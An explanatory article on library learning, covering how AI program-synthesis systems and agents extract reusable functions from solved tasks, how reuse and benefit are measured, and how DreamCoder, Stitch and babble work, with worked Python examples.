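# Library learning: how AI agents turn solved tasks into reusable functions, and whether this helps them later

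## What library learning is and how its effect is measured

Library learning is a family of methods in which an AI system finds what its solutions to past tasks have in common and keeps the common part for later tasks. That part may be a function in a program, a lemma (an intermediate result) in a mathematical proof, or a routine that a robot can run. Programmers do the same by hand when they turn repeated code into a function. Much of the early research was in program synthesis, the branch of AI concerned with writing programs automatically. Most recent systems use language models, neural networks that learn to predict text and can also write code, proofs and plans.

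Suppose a system has solved three small tasks in Python. Each starts from a text file of numbers, with "n/a" for missing entries. The tasks are to find total sales, the highest temperature, and the number of exam marks on record.

```python
words = open("sales.txt").read().split()
known = [w for w in words if w != "n/a"]
values = [float(w) for w in known]
print(sum(values))

words = open("heat.txt").read().split()
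known = [w for w in words if w != "n/a"]
values = [float(w) for w in known]
print(max(values))

words = open("exams.txt").read().split()
known = [w for w in words if w != "n/a"]
values = [float(w) for w in known]
print(len(values))
```

Only the file name and the last line differ. One function captures the rest, with the file name as a parameter, a blank that each call fills in:

```python
def numbers(path):
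    words = open(path).read().split()
    known = [w for w in words if w != "n/a"]
    return [float(w) for w in known]
```

A fourth task asks for the gap between the highest and the lowest price. It now takes two lines, where it would have taken four:

```python
prices = numbers("prices.txt")
print(max(prices) - min(prices))
```

A reusable piece of code like `numbers` is called an abstraction, and the library is the store that holds these abstractions. Several systems decide which functions to keep by compression, which means shortening a set of programs, with the library's own length included in the total. The three original solutions took 12 lines. With `numbers`, the total is seven lines, four for the function and three for the calls to it. If the system had solved only the sales task, adding the function would have increased the total from four lines to five.

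### The cycle

Library learning systems follow the same cycle. The system solves some tasks, extracts what the solutions have in common, and stores the result in a library. When a new task arrives, it retrieves the entries that look relevant and reuses them, and the new solution becomes material for the next round. DreamCoder (2020), the model for much later work, alternated in this way between solving tasks and building a library.

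Systems differ most at the second step. Some search methodically for the function that would most shorten the whole set of solutions. Others prompt a language model to propose one. Still others skip the comparison and save each successful solution almost unchanged.

In *Dynamic Agent Skills*, Li (2026) surveyed 124 papers on such libraries, 103 of them from the first five months of 2026. Li divided the cycle more finely, into eight stages. The additions include checking an entry before it is added to the library, and repairing or removing it afterwards. Li found repeated evidence that both matter, and some evidence that retrieval from a flat, unorganised list gets worse as the library grows.

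### Where an agent can keep experience

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, where it takes an action, receives the result and then acts again. It can store information about past actions and their results in four places.

Further training can put experience into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so the agent doesn't have to look it up. However, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an experience spread across the weights is hard to locate, correct or delete, and that repeated training can erase abilities the model already had.

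Keeping trajectories is simpler. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including observations, actions and outcome, which the agent can reread when a similar task comes up. The record preserves the circumstances of the attempt, which helps with later correction but can also mislead the agent. According to *From Storage to Experience* (2026), agents strongly tend to follow past successes, so a small change of context can cause errors.

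The other two places are written lessons ("check for missing entries before converting to numbers") and callable code such as `numbers`. A lesson works only if the agent reads it and acts on it correctly, while code runs as written. According to Li's comparison, a system can also often test code directly before storing it, but can check most written lessons only indirectly.

Lessons and code both need consolidation, the step that turns separate solutions or records into fewer, more general entries. To write a general lesson or function, a system must drop some detail, and it may drop the wrong detail or mistake a coincidence for a rule. Storing a trajectory or training on it does not require deciding which parts matter. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes consolidation as particularly neglected and reports that systems generally rely on developer-written rules or periodic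 summaries by a language model, both of which are fragile and hard to validate.

### What a library can save, and what it costs

The clearest argument for a library is that it can reduce the number of sequences a program synthesiser has to search. Suppose a synthesiser tries combinations of 20 basic operations on a task that needs six of them in a row. There are 20⁶, or 64 million, sequences of that length. If one library function performs three of those six steps, the solution needs only four steps from 21 options, and there are 21⁴, or about 194,000, such sequences. The same gain applies in theorem proving, where automated methods typically find shorter proofs more easily, as Xin (2025) notes in *Automated Discovery of Tactic Libraries for Interactive Theorem Proving*.

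A library can also make the search larger. Adding 100 functions that the task does not need raises the number of possible six-step sequences from 64 million (20⁶) to about 3 trillion (120⁶). Language models do not search these sequences blindly, but every library entry they read lengthens the prompt and adds a chance to pick the wrong function.

*Is This LLM Library Learning?* (Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues, 2026) collects other reasons that builders of language-model systems have given to expect a benefit. Library functions may be simpler and more reliable than code written afresh for each task. In the example above, an agent that calls `numbers` cannot forget to remove "n/a", a mistake that would stop the program with an error. Writing a general tool first and then applying it may split a hard problem into two easier ones. Old entries may also serve as worked examples, and the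 agent does not have to work out a stored tool again.

A library's benefits have to outweigh the tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and write) spent building and reading it, and the harm done when the agent chooses the wrong function. The token use is easy to calculate. Suppose building a library takes 50,000 tokens, consulting it takes 500 per task, and each successful use saves 3,000. The library must then help 34 times over 100 tasks to break even, but only 184 times over 1,000 tasks, or in fewer than one task in five. A claim of lower cost therefore means little unless it specifies whether construction is included and how many uses that expense is spread over. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a critical review of how researchers evaluate tools and skills, makes this point about several well-known systems. In one system that Berlot-Attwell and colleagues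 ran, reading the library alone typically raised the cost of answering by 17 to 40%.

Choosing the wrong function can produce wrong results as well as waste tokens. If a weather file marks a failed sensor with -999, `numbers` will return that value as a temperature, and the program will report an absurd minimum without any error message. A larger library adds to the risk. Zhang describes an experiment on 38 task-model pairs. For each pair, every skill (a library entry that an agent can call or follow) in a small set had raised the pass rate when tried alone. When the experimenters expanded these sets to 202 skills, the pooled pass rate fell by 21 percentage points. They had picked the pairs because the skills helped there, so the figure is not an estimate for libraries in general, but the experiment does show that individually good entries can add up to a worse library.

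### Use and reuse

An entry has a single use if it appears in the solution of only one task. It may have helped with that task, perhaps by breaking the problem into parts, but the system gained nothing by keeping it afterward. Direct reuse means that solutions to at least two different tasks call or copy the entry unchanged. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues count reuse in the same way, so a lemma that appears in n + 1 proofs has n reuses.

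Soft reuse is looser. Here the solutions to at least two different tasks adapt the entry as an example, as when a programmer copies the body of `numbers` and replaces "n/a" with another marker. To detect this in proofs, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues compare a lemma L with a finished proof P:

soft use = |LCS(L, P)| / |L|

LCS is the longest common subsequence, the longest series of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If a lemma has 50 tokens and 40 of them appear in the proof in the same order, the score is 40/50, or 0.8. Extra material in the proof does not lower the score, since a proof should contain more than one lemma. A lemma counts as softly reused when its score passes a chosen threshold in the solutions of two tasks. The measure tends to favour short lemmas and misses heavy paraphrase, so the researchers also compared the texts by meaning.

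### Learning, or more attempts

Reuse has to be measured separately because it can't be inferred from the success rate. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si observed in *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) that a weak model can fail even with an excellent library, while a strong one can ignore a useless library and solve the task from first principles. The success rate can also rise with almost no reuse, as it did for the theorem-proving system LEGO-Prover.

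When a system with a library solves more tasks, a common alternative explanation is that it made more attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At p = 0.2, a single attempt solves 20% of tasks and three attempts solve about 49%, provided something can recognise the correct answer. A system that uses three times as much computation as the baseline to write, check and consult a library could therefore show a gain of that size even if the library did not help.

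*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of robot agents that write their own control code, lists four further explanations for a rising score: the test tasks are familiar, the agent has information that a real robot would lack, its budget is larger, or it was lucky. Luck is easy to underrate. Zhang works through a case in which a library has no effect and every task succeeds half the time. With three runs per task with the library and three without, 34% of the tasks would appear to have got worse.

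An agent may do better on a task because it has practised it, so measuring the library's effect requires held-out tasks, which played no part in building the library. A different task tests the library much harder than a practised task with a new starting position. Some agents keep adding to their library during the test. Each task is still new when the agent reaches it, but the result also depends on the order of the tasks.

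Two comparisons address the remaining doubt about computation. The first runs the same system without its accumulated library. Wang and colleagues do this by starting every task with an empty library, and the difference in success is the effect of the inherited library. The second is the matched budget, in which systems with and without a library use about the same computation, money or time. Wang and colleagues also divide the time of one long session among three fresh attempts without a library and keep the best attempt. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues match systems by tokens, weighted by price for commercial models.

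*Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2026) shows that a plain agent can outperform agents with learned skills or memory when their budgets are matched. It compared a plain agent with three methods that build up workflows, code skills or reasoning strategies while an agent works on websites. The plain agent could take 15 steps per task instead of 10, and a simple rule removed duplicated text from the pages it read. With the model Gemini 3 Flash on WebArena, a benchmark of multi-step web tasks, the plain agent solved 44.8% of tasks at about 74,000 tokens each, while the other three methods solved 39.3 to 41.0% at 83,000 to 107,000. The plain agent also had the highest average success rate with two other models, though with one of them it used slightly more tokens than two of the other methods.

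Hajimiri and colleagues acknowledge that the match was only approximate, because a limit on steps does not fix the number of tokens. Zhang cautions more generally that a comparison without a matched budget is still valid, but shows whether to switch on the whole package, including its extra computation. A claim that the library itself makes better use of resources needs the matched comparison, or at least a full account of success relative to the resources used.

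### A finished library and the procedure that builds it

Zhang also distinguishes testing a finished library from testing the procedure that builds it. To test a finished library, an experimenter freezes it, gives it to an agent and compares the results with those of an agent that has no library. This is enough to decide whether to install that library, but it is weak evidence of whether the same method would produce a good one again from other tasks, or from the same tasks in another order.

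In SkillsBench, a benchmark that Zhang discusses, agents benefited from good skills but did not produce such skills themselves. Skills curated for each task raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 configurations. In the three configurations where agents wrote their own skills, they did worse than with no skills.

An experimenter testing a library-learning procedure has to treat the order of tasks, the rule for admitting entries and everything already in the library as part of the procedure. Ideally, the experimenter rebuilds the library from scratch several times and counts the resources this takes. Few studies have the resources to do so. Wang and colleagues repeated most of their runs three times, including building the library. Zhang lists as an open problem how to judge a rule for admitting entries without rerunning the library's entire history.

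For each case, we need to establish what the system extracts from its solved tasks, whether later solutions reuse it directly or softly, and whether the system does better than it would have on the same budget without a library.

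## DreamCoder: alternating between solving tasks and building a library

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that writes short programs from a few examples of what they should do. For example, given several pairs of lists like [7 2 3] and [4 3 8], it searches for a program that reverses the first list and adds one to each number to produce the second. The system starts with basic operations and a set of related tasks, and builds a library as it solves them. Language models now write programs of this length directly, so DreamCoder's scores are mainly of historical interest. Its design still matters because it has an explicit rule for choosing which functions to keep, and because its developers tested it with each main part removed in turn.

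### Earlier systems

DreamCoder grew out of Bayesian multitask program learning, in which a system works on many tasks together and infers from them which kinds of program are generally probable. In 2010 Liang, Jordan and Klein did this with a stochastic grammar, a set of rules for building programs with a probability attached to each choice. *Bootstrap Learning via Modular Concept Discovery* (Dechter, Malmaud and colleagues, 2013) turned this into a repeated cycle called Exploration-Compression. In each round the system lists the most probable programs under its current grammar and checks which tasks they solve. It then chooses one solution per solved task so that the whole set contains as few distinct parts as possible, and adds the recurring parts to the library.

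Dechter and colleagues illustrate this with the tasks of producing 4², 5², 6², 7² and 8². If each number is simply multiplied by itself, the program for 4 × 4 has four distinct parts (counting the whole program as a part), and each further product adds three. Building a squaring function and applying it to each number takes seven parts for the first task, but only two more for each later one. Both methods total 13 parts after four tasks. After five, the total is 15 with the squaring function and 16 without it.

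The cycle could work well on one set of tasks and stall on another. *Using the Language of Thought* (Dechter, 2018) reports that a plain search through 150,000 expressions solved only 3% of one set of tasks, while Exploration-Compression solved nearly 100% when it examined enough programs per round. But on a set of small logic functions, most of the ten runs stalled at around 50%.

Exploration-Compression can store only complete pieces of code that already occur in its solutions. Its successor EC², described in *Library Learning for Neurally-Guided Bayesian Program Induction* (Ellis, Morales and colleagues, 2018), can also store code with blanks to fill in. If one program replaces full stops with hyphens and another replaces hyphens with commas, EC² can extract a general replacement function with the two characters as parameters. It also uses a neural network to guide the search. DreamCoder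 keeps this structure, but it can also find shared code that appears only after it rewrites the solutions.

### Waking: searching for programs

DreamCoder repeats a cycle of one "wake" phase and two "sleep" phases, a scheme that DreamProver and VeriBase later adapted to mathematical proofs. During the wake phase it looks for the best program for each task:

ρₓ = argmax over ρ of P[ρ | x, L], where P[ρ | x, L] ∝ P[x | ρ] · P[ρ | L]

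Here x is a task, ρ (rho) is a candidate program, and L is the current library, including the basic operations. "Argmax over ρ" means the program that gives the highest value, which is called ρₓ. The vertical bar means "given", so P[ρ | x, L] is the probability of a program given the task and the library. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".

P[x | ρ] measures how well the program fits the task. When a task consists of exact inputs and outputs, it is 1 if the program gets every output right and 0 if it doesn't. P[ρ | L] is the program's probability before the task is taken into account. DreamCoder builds a program by choosing one function after another, and multiplies the probabilities of those choices. If every choice had a probability of one in ten, a program with five choices would have a probability of one in 100,000. Programs that are short when written with the current library's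 functions are therefore more probable.

To search for a solution, DreamCoder first uses a neural network to estimate from the task's examples which library functions the solution will need. It then generates programs from the most to the least probable, runs each one, and stops at a time limit. For each task, it keeps the best working programs, up to five.

### First sleep phase: extracting functions

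In the first sleep phase, called abstraction, DreamCoder looks for a library that would make the solutions it has found shorter:

L = argmax over L of P[L] · ∏ₓ max over ρ of P[x | ρ] · P[ρ | L]

In this equation, ρ ranges over the refactorings of ρₓ, which are programs that do the same thing as ρₓ but are written differently. For each task, the "max" picks the refactoring that scores best with the proposed library. DreamCoder then multiplies these scores over all tasks x in its training set X (∏ₓ). P[L] is the library's probability, which falls as the library gets longer. In the version of *DreamCoder* that Ellis, Wong and colleagues published at a programming-languages conference in 2021, P[L] is proportional to exp(−λ · size), where "size" is the total size of the library functions and λ sets how heavily to penalise it.

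Taking the negative logarithm turns this into a rule about description length, the number of bits needed to write something down:

total length = −log P[L] + Σₓ min over ρ of (−log P[x | ρ] · P[ρ | L])

The first term is the length of the library, and the second is the sum (Σₓ) of the lengths of the shortest available refactorings. The logarithm applies to the whole product in the brackets. DreamCoder minimises the total. This is the same calculation as with `numbers`, where a four-line function was worth adding for three tasks but not for one.

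Refactoring matters because two solutions can share an idea without sharing much text. Ellis and colleagues give the example of doubling every number in a list and subtracting one from every number. In Python, two such programs might look like this:

```python
def double_all(xs):
    if xs == []: return []
    return [xs[0] + xs[0]] + double_all(xs[1:])

def subtract_one(xs):
    if xs == []: return []
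    return [xs[0] - 1] + subtract_one(xs[1:])
```

Both programs process the first number and then call themselves on the rest of the list. To make the common part explicit, DreamCoder has to rewrite `xs[0] + xs[0]` as a small function applied to `xs[0]`, and do the same with `xs[0] - 1`. After that it can extract a function that applies any operation `f` to every element:

```python
def apply_to_all(f, xs):
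    if xs == []: return []
    return [f(xs[0])] + apply_to_all(f, xs[1:])
```

Programmers call this function `map`. It shortens the two original solutions and is useful for any later task that changes each element of a list.

This is difficult because each of these two small programs has about 10¹⁴ possible refactorings. DreamCoder considers only refactorings within a limited number of rewriting steps, usually three, and stores them in a shared structure. For example, if a program had 40 places that could each be written in two ways, the structure could store the 80 options once instead of listing all 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, complete programs. In the `map` example, Ellis and colleagues represented all 10¹⁴ refactorings with a million nodes, which took minutes to calculate. DreamCoder then adds the function that most improves the score to the library, and repeats this until no addition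 helps.

### Second sleep phase: training the network

In the second sleep phase, called dreaming, DreamCoder trains the network that guides its search:

train Q(ρ | x) ≈ P[ρ | x, L], where x ~ X or x ~ L

Q(ρ | x) is the network's estimate of how probable program ρ is for task x. The sign ≈ means "approximately equal to", and ~ means "drawn from". Half the training examples are replays, which are real tasks from X with the solutions found in the wake phase. The other half are invented tasks, which Ellis and colleagues call fantasies or dreams. To invent a task, DreamCoder assembles a random program from library functions and runs it on inputs from the training tasks. Those inputs and the program's outputs become the new task.

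The invented tasks are necessary because DreamCoder typically has only 100 to 200 real ones, too few to train a large network. They also improve as the library grows. Randomly combining basic drawing commands mostly produces line segments, while randomly combining learned drawing functions produces structured pictures.

DreamCoder invents a task by generating a random program, then solves the task and trains the network on the most probable solution it finds instead of the original program. This trains the network to favor one standard way of writing each program and avoid pointless variants, such as adding zero. In one test, a network trained with the conventional method added zero at a rate of 31.9%, compared with 2.5% for the same type of network trained with DreamCoder's method.

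### From filtering to sorting

The best-known example of DreamCoder's library comes from its work on lists of numbers. It first learned `filter`, which keeps the elements that meet a condition. It used `filter` to build a function that finds the maximum of a list, then used that function to build one that finds the nth largest element. Finally, it used the nth-largest function to sort lists.

The following Python code, which is not DreamCoder's own, illustrates how such functions can build on one another. It sorts a list of numbers from largest to smallest, provided no number repeats.

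```python
def keep(test, xs):          # filter
    return [x for x in xs if test(x)]

def maximum(xs):
    return keep(lambda x: keep(lambda y: y > x, xs) == [], xs)[0]

def nth_largest(n, xs):
    return maximum(keep(lambda x: len(keep(lambda y: y > x, xs)) >= n-1, xs))

def sort_list(xs):
    return [nth_largest(n, xs) for n in range(1, len(xs) + 1)]
```

The maximum is the element with no larger element in the list. To find the third largest, the code discards every element with fewer than two larger ones and takes the maximum of the rest. The code then sorts the list by finding the largest element, the second largest, and so on.

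After six rounds of learning, DreamCoder took less than ten minutes to find a solution with five function calls. The same program has 32 calls when written with only the starting operations. Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for this longer version would take more than 10⁷² years. DreamCoder avoided that search because practising on other tasks in its set of 109 led it to build the intermediate functions.

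This is direct reuse, which the compression rule favours. New programs call the library functions unchanged, and so do new library functions.

### Breadth and depth

A library shortens programs but adds choices at each step. Ellis and colleagues express this trade-off as a rough rule:

search cost ≈ breadth^depth

Depth is the size of the program, and breadth is the number of functions with a high probability at each step. The table applies the rule to a sorting program with 32 steps in the starting language. The numbers of choices per step are invented for illustration.

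| Situation | Choices per step | Steps | Candidate programs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting operations only | 10 | 32 | 10³² |
| 20 useful functions added | 30 | 5 | 2.4 × 10⁷ |
| 20 useless functions added | 30 | 32 | 1.9 × 10⁴⁷ |
| 20 useful functions, with a network that narrows the choice | 5 | 5 | 3,125 |

The useless functions make the search about 10¹⁵ times larger than without a library. Even functions that shorten the solution a little can slow the search down. On this task, adding 20 functions makes the search smaller only if they cut the solution from 32 steps to 21 or fewer.

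The network limits this harm. If it identifies a function as irrelevant from the examples, that function adds little to the effective breadth of the search. DreamCoder therefore needs both sleep phases, which makes removing either one an informative test.

### What DreamCoder could do after learning

Text editing gives the clearest comparison of the system before and after learning. Ellis and colleagues trained DreamCoder on 128 automatically generated tasks, such as turning "Alan Turing" into "A.T.", and tested it on 108 problems from a 2017 program synthesis competition. With ten minutes per problem, it solved 4 of them (3.7%) before learning and 86 (79.6%) afterwards. The average search time fell from 235 seconds to 40.

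The best program in the competition, CVC4, solved 82.4% of the problems, with an hour and eight processors for each. With the same time and processors, DreamCoder solved 84.3%, or two more problems. The competition also supplied a separate hand-built set of operations for each problem, whereas DreamCoder used one learned library for all of them. The test problems came from a different source than the training tasks, so memorised answers probably don't explain the improvement. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the library from that of the network.

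In the drawing experiments, DreamCoder had to write programs that reproduced pictures by moving a simulated pen, as in the teaching language LOGO. There were 160 pictures, half for training and half for testing. DreamCoder learned library functions for polygons, circles and spirals. It also learned a function that took a drawing program as input and repeated the result around a centre, producing radial symmetry. In a similar experiment with 107 towers of toy blocks, it learned functions for arches, staircases and bridges. It solved nearly all the test tasks in both areas.

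Ellis and colleagues also tested DreamCoder with a smaller starting library, which contained arithmetic and general list operations such as `map`. The tasks were to find 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical data. DreamCoder built functions for adding vectors and finding their lengths, then a general form of the inverse-square law, which it used for both gravity and electrostatic force. After eight cycles it had solved 93% of the tasks.

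In the 2021 version, Ellis and colleagues report that figure as the best of five runs, which averaged 84.3%. The older EC² averaged 81.1% over three runs, with a best result of 86.6%, so DreamCoder's average advantage was only about three percentage points. DreamCoder was also scored on the same 60 tasks it learned from. The experiment shows that it could build a vocabulary for physics out of general operations, but gives little evidence of how well it would perform on new laws.

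The advantage was clearer in an experiment on basic programming. DreamCoder started with a dozen operations from the 1959 version of the language Lisp, plus a way to write recursive functions, which call themselves. It solved all 20 introductory tasks with a library of 11 functions. Most of these built on `fold`, which combines the elements of a list into one result, and `unfold`, which does the reverse. EC² built 14 functions, but they were less general, and it failed on the harder tasks that involved pairing up two lists.

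### Removing one part at a time

Ellis and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to find out how much it contributes. They ran DreamCoder without the abstraction phase, so it had a trained network but couldn't add functions to its library. They also ran it without the network, so it had a growing library but less guidance on when to use each function. They ran these tests in six areas: lists, text editing, drawing, towers, text patterns and mathematical curves.

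The full system solved at least as many held-out tasks as the best alternative in every area. The gap was widest for drawing and towers, where the full system approached 100% and neither reduced version got above 60%. This is strong evidence that the library helps, because the version without abstraction still had a network and practised on the same tasks. Some of the gain may be indirect, because without a library the invented tasks are also simpler, which gives the network poorer material to learn from.

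The text-pattern tasks show what library learning and the network each contribute. In one task, the system was given five prices, including $5.70 and $3.40, and had to find a pattern that could generate more. The full system produced examples like $2.40. Without library learning it produced strings such as "$5=50", and without the network it produced "$873.30", a valid price but unlike the ones it had been given.

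Ellis and colleagues also tested whether extracting the shared parts of past solutions works better than storing the solutions whole. They compared DreamCoder with two "Memorize" baselines, one with a network and one without, which add each complete solution to the library as a new function. DreamCoder did at least as well as both in every area.

The rule about breadth and depth may explain why. Suppose a system starts with 10 operations and solves 100 tasks. Memorising every solution gives it 110 choices per step, compared with 30 for a system that extracts 20 shared functions. If both systems could write a new program in five steps, the memorising system would have over 600 times as many candidates to search. It will often need more steps, because a stored program that doubles every number cannot be adjusted to subtract one, whereas `map` can do either.

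The benefit of DreamCoder's new refactoring method is less certain. To compare it fairly with EC², Ellis and colleagues had EC² work on a random sample of tasks in each round, as DreamCoder does. That change alone made learning about six times faster for lists and text, and 15 times faster for curves, without improving the library. Compared with this faster EC², the new refactoring method helped most with lists and only modestly with drawing and towers.

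Extra computation could also explain DreamCoder's improvement. Training typically took around a day on 20 to 100 processors, or 480 to 2,400 processor-hours, which the ten-minute limit for text editing does not include. A baseline with no learned library provides a rough check. It searched for 24 hours on every task, trying up to 400 million programs each time. For 108 text problems, that comes to 2,592 processor-hours even at one processor per problem, more than the top of the typical training range. DreamCoder still did at least as well in every area. The computing budgets were not formally matched, but this result makes it hard to attribute the whole improvement to longer searching.

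### Deeper libraries and better results

Across the six areas, DreamCoder tended to solve more tasks when its library had more layers, with learned functions calling other learned functions, as sorting did. The correlation was 0.79, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The number of functions in the library also correlated with the number of tasks solved, but more weakly.

The correlation between depth and success does not establish that depth causes success, though the sorting example shows one way it could. Success also causes depth, because a system that solves harder tasks has more complex programs from which to extract functions. The data points are also successive cycles of the same runs, so measures that improve with training will tend to rise together. The network affected both as well, since it led to deeper libraries and also improved results among libraries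 of equal depth. A direct test would change the depth of a finished library while keeping the network and the computation the same.

### Limits

DreamCoder's developers provided its starting language. For drawing, they supplied a pen, loops, and arithmetic on angles and distances. For lists and text, they supplied `map`, `fold` and other standard functions. They also chose a type of network to suit each area, such as one designed for images when the task was to copy a picture. These choices made many solutions feasible to find before learning began.

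Ellis and colleagues specify that the tasks should range from easy to hard and that the same functions should be useful throughout. The system must solve a few tasks in the starting language before it can extract any functions. Combining easy list problems with hard problems about networks of connected points would not work, because functions learned from the lists would not help with the networks. The results therefore show what a library can do when tasks are closely related, but not when an agent meets a mixture of unrelated ones.

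Most of the tasks also had exact answers that a short program could express. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that real-world data is often much messier, and that human programmers learn more than functions. Programmers also learn data types, common idioms and ways of organising larger programs, which DreamCoder did not try to learn.

DreamCoder needed a lot of computing time when it started with very few built-in operations. In the basic programming experiment, it took about five days on 64 processors, or nearly a year of processor time, to solve 20 introductory tasks. Ellis and colleagues concluded that learning everything from scratch was unlikely to be the best approach, and recommended starting with richer sets of built-in operations.

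The abstraction phase was a bottleneck because its computation grows exponentially with the number of rewriting steps allowed. Comparing every candidate function with every program was also too slow, so DreamCoder used an approximate search that kept only the most promising candidates. Stitch and babble later made this phase much faster.

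## Stitch and babble: finding shared functions by compression

Two faster alternatives to DreamCoder's extraction phase appeared at the same programming-languages conference in January 2023. Both take a corpus of finished programs and return library functions together with a shorter version of the corpus. Neither solves tasks itself. Stitch, from *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2023), searches for shared code in the programs as written. Babble, from *BABBLE* (Cao, Kunkel and colleagues, 2022), also accepts equations such as x + y = y + x, which it uses to recognise equivalent code written in different ways. LILO later used Stitch as its extraction step.

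### What a function has to save

Bowers and colleagues illustrate compression with three small programs. In Python they look like this:

```python
lambda x:  3 + (2 + 4) * 2
lambda xs: map(lambda x: 3 + 4 * (3 + x), xs)
lambda x:  2 * (3 + x * (2 + 1))
```

All three multiply two values and add 3 to the result. One function can do this for all of them:

```python
def fn0(a, b):
    return 3 + a * b

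lambda x:  fn0(2 + 4, 2)
lambda xs: map(lambda x: fn0(4, 3 + x), xs)
lambda x:  2 * fn0(x, 2 + 1)
```

In this comparison of the two versions, each number, variable, operator and function name counts as one symbol, while brackets, commas and the `lambda` parts that name a program's inputs don't count.

| | Without `fn0` | With `fn0` |
|---|---:|---:|
| First program | 7 | 5 |
| Second program | 9 | 7 |
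| Third program | 9 | 7 |
| Body of `fn0` | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 25 | 24 |

The programs shrink from 25 symbols to 19, but storing the body of `fn0` in the library adds five symbols, so the total falls by one.

Each call saves two symbols, because the name `fn0` replaces three fixed ones (3, + and *). Suppose a function has s fixed symbols, a body of b symbols and n uses, and each parameter appears once in the body. Then:

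net saving = n(s − 1) − b

For `fn0` this is 3 × 2 − 5 = 1. With only two uses it would be 2 × 2 − 5 = −1, and the function would make the code longer. A function with a single fixed symbol, such as `a + b`, never shortens the code, however often it occurs. A parameter that appears twice in a function saves more than the formula gives, because the argument is written only once in `square(2 + 4)`, instead of twice as in `(2 + 4) * (2 + 4)`.

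In their experiments, Bowers and colleagues instead give a weight of 1 to each lambda and each application of a function to an argument, and a weight of 100 to every other symbol. With these weights, adding `fn0` reduces the total by 102 if it is used three times and increases it by 100 if it is used twice, so the conclusion is the same.

### How Stitch searches

Stitch builds each candidate function from the outside in. It starts with a single hole, written ??, which stands for code it has not chosen yet. It then fills one hole at a time, either with something complete, such as a number or a parameter, or with an operation that has holes of its own. After each step it checks where the partial function matches the corpus. This is one route to `fn0`:

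| Partial function | Places it matches | Most it could save |
|---|---:|---:|
| `?? + ??` | 6 | 30 |
| `3 + ??` | 4 | 24 |
| `3 + ?? * ??` | 3 | 21 |

The partial function `3 + ??` matches the main sum in each program and also the `3 + x` inside the second one. When Stitch fills the `??` hole with a multiplication, `3 + x` no longer matches. Filling a hole can remove matches but never add any, so Stitch only has to recheck the places that matched before.

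The last column of the table gives an upper bound on the saving. A call cannot save more than the whole piece of code it replaces, so the bound is the total size of the matches:

upper bound = Σ size(e), over all matches e

The matches for `3 + ??` have 7, 7, 7 and 3 symbols, so 24 is the upper bound on what any function built from `3 + ??` can save. If Stitch has already found a complete function that saves more than a partial function's bound, it discards the partial function and everything it could build from it. For example, `2 + ??` matches only `2 + 4` and `2 + 1`, so its bound is 6. Stitch would discard it if a complete function already saved 10 symbols.

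Stitch also discards a partial function when a better version must exist. The function `a + b * c` matches the same three places as `fn0`, but `a` is 3 every time. Keeping `a` as a parameter would lengthen the total by two symbols instead of shortening it by one, so Stitch puts the 3 into the function. If two parameters always receive the same value as each other, Stitch merges them.

A search without such shortcuts is impractical. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding the single best function is NP-complete even in a much simpler setting, so no known method is fast on every corpus. Bowers and colleagues switched off Stitch's shortcuts on eight sets of programs. Without the upper bound, Stitch examined 12 to 208 times as many partial functions. Without the rule about constant arguments, it ran out of memory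 on five of the eight sets. With every shortcut off, it could not finish any set within 90 minutes and 50 GB of memory.

Once Stitch has found the best function, it rewrites the corpus with that function and searches again. Later functions can therefore call earlier ones, as in DreamCoder. In each round, Stitch finds the function that compresses the corpus most, apart from a rare exception involving constant arguments. The full set of functions may still not be the best possible, because a different first choice might have led to a better combination.

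### Speed and memory

Bowers and colleagues compared Stitch with DreamCoder's extraction phase on list, text-editing, drawing, tower and physics solutions from DreamCoder's own runs. Both tools extracted the same number of functions. Stitch ran on one processor and DreamCoder on eight, yet Stitch was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster, taking tens of milliseconds per function. It also used less than a hundredth of the memory. On lists, Stitch usually compressed the solutions better than DreamCoder but sometimes did worse, because it has trouble discovering functions that take other functions as input. In the other four areas, it always compressed them at least as well.

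Stitch could also handle much longer programs. Bowers and colleagues ran it on eight sets of 250 programs that produced technical drawings or planned block towers. The average program length in each set ranged from 76 to 189 symbols. DreamCoder's extraction phase found no functions in any of these sets, even with hours of computation and 256 GB of memory. Stitch extracted up to ten functions from each set in 0.2 to 77 seconds, using less than 1 GB of memory.

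They then checked whether the functions also shortened programs that Stitch had not seen. They gave Stitch 80% of each set of programs, measured compression on the remaining 20%, and repeated this 50 times with different splits. Programs for drawing nuts and bolts became 12.0 times shorter in the training set and 11.6 times shorter in the held-out set. The gap was widest for programs that build bridge-shaped towers, which became 4.4 times shorter in the training set and 3.8 times shorter in the held-out set.

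So the functions were not specific to the programs they came from. But this corpus may have been unusually easy to compress. Cao and colleagues suspect that its creators generated the nuts-and-bolts programs automatically from hand-designed functions, such as one for a scaled polygon. If so, Stitch was partly recovering functions that people had already designed.

### When equivalent code looks different

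Stitch compares code symbol by symbol, so it can miss expressions that do the same thing but are written differently. For example, `2 * 8` and `7 * 2` both double a number, but the pattern `2 * a` matches only the first. Stitch can miss shared functions like `map` for the same reason, since they may appear only after the code is rewritten.

As a compromise, Bowers and colleagues had a prototype of Stitch search programs after a single step of DreamCoder's rewriting. They looked for five general list functions, including `map`, `filter` and `fold`. The prototype found all five in 51 minutes when they added DreamCoder's way of scoring candidates. DreamCoder found three with three rewriting steps, and needed four steps and about 63 hours to find all five.

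Babble can use any equation that holds in the domain. The expressions 2 + 1 and 1 + 3 both add 1 to a number, but a tool that compares them position by position finds only the plus sign in common.

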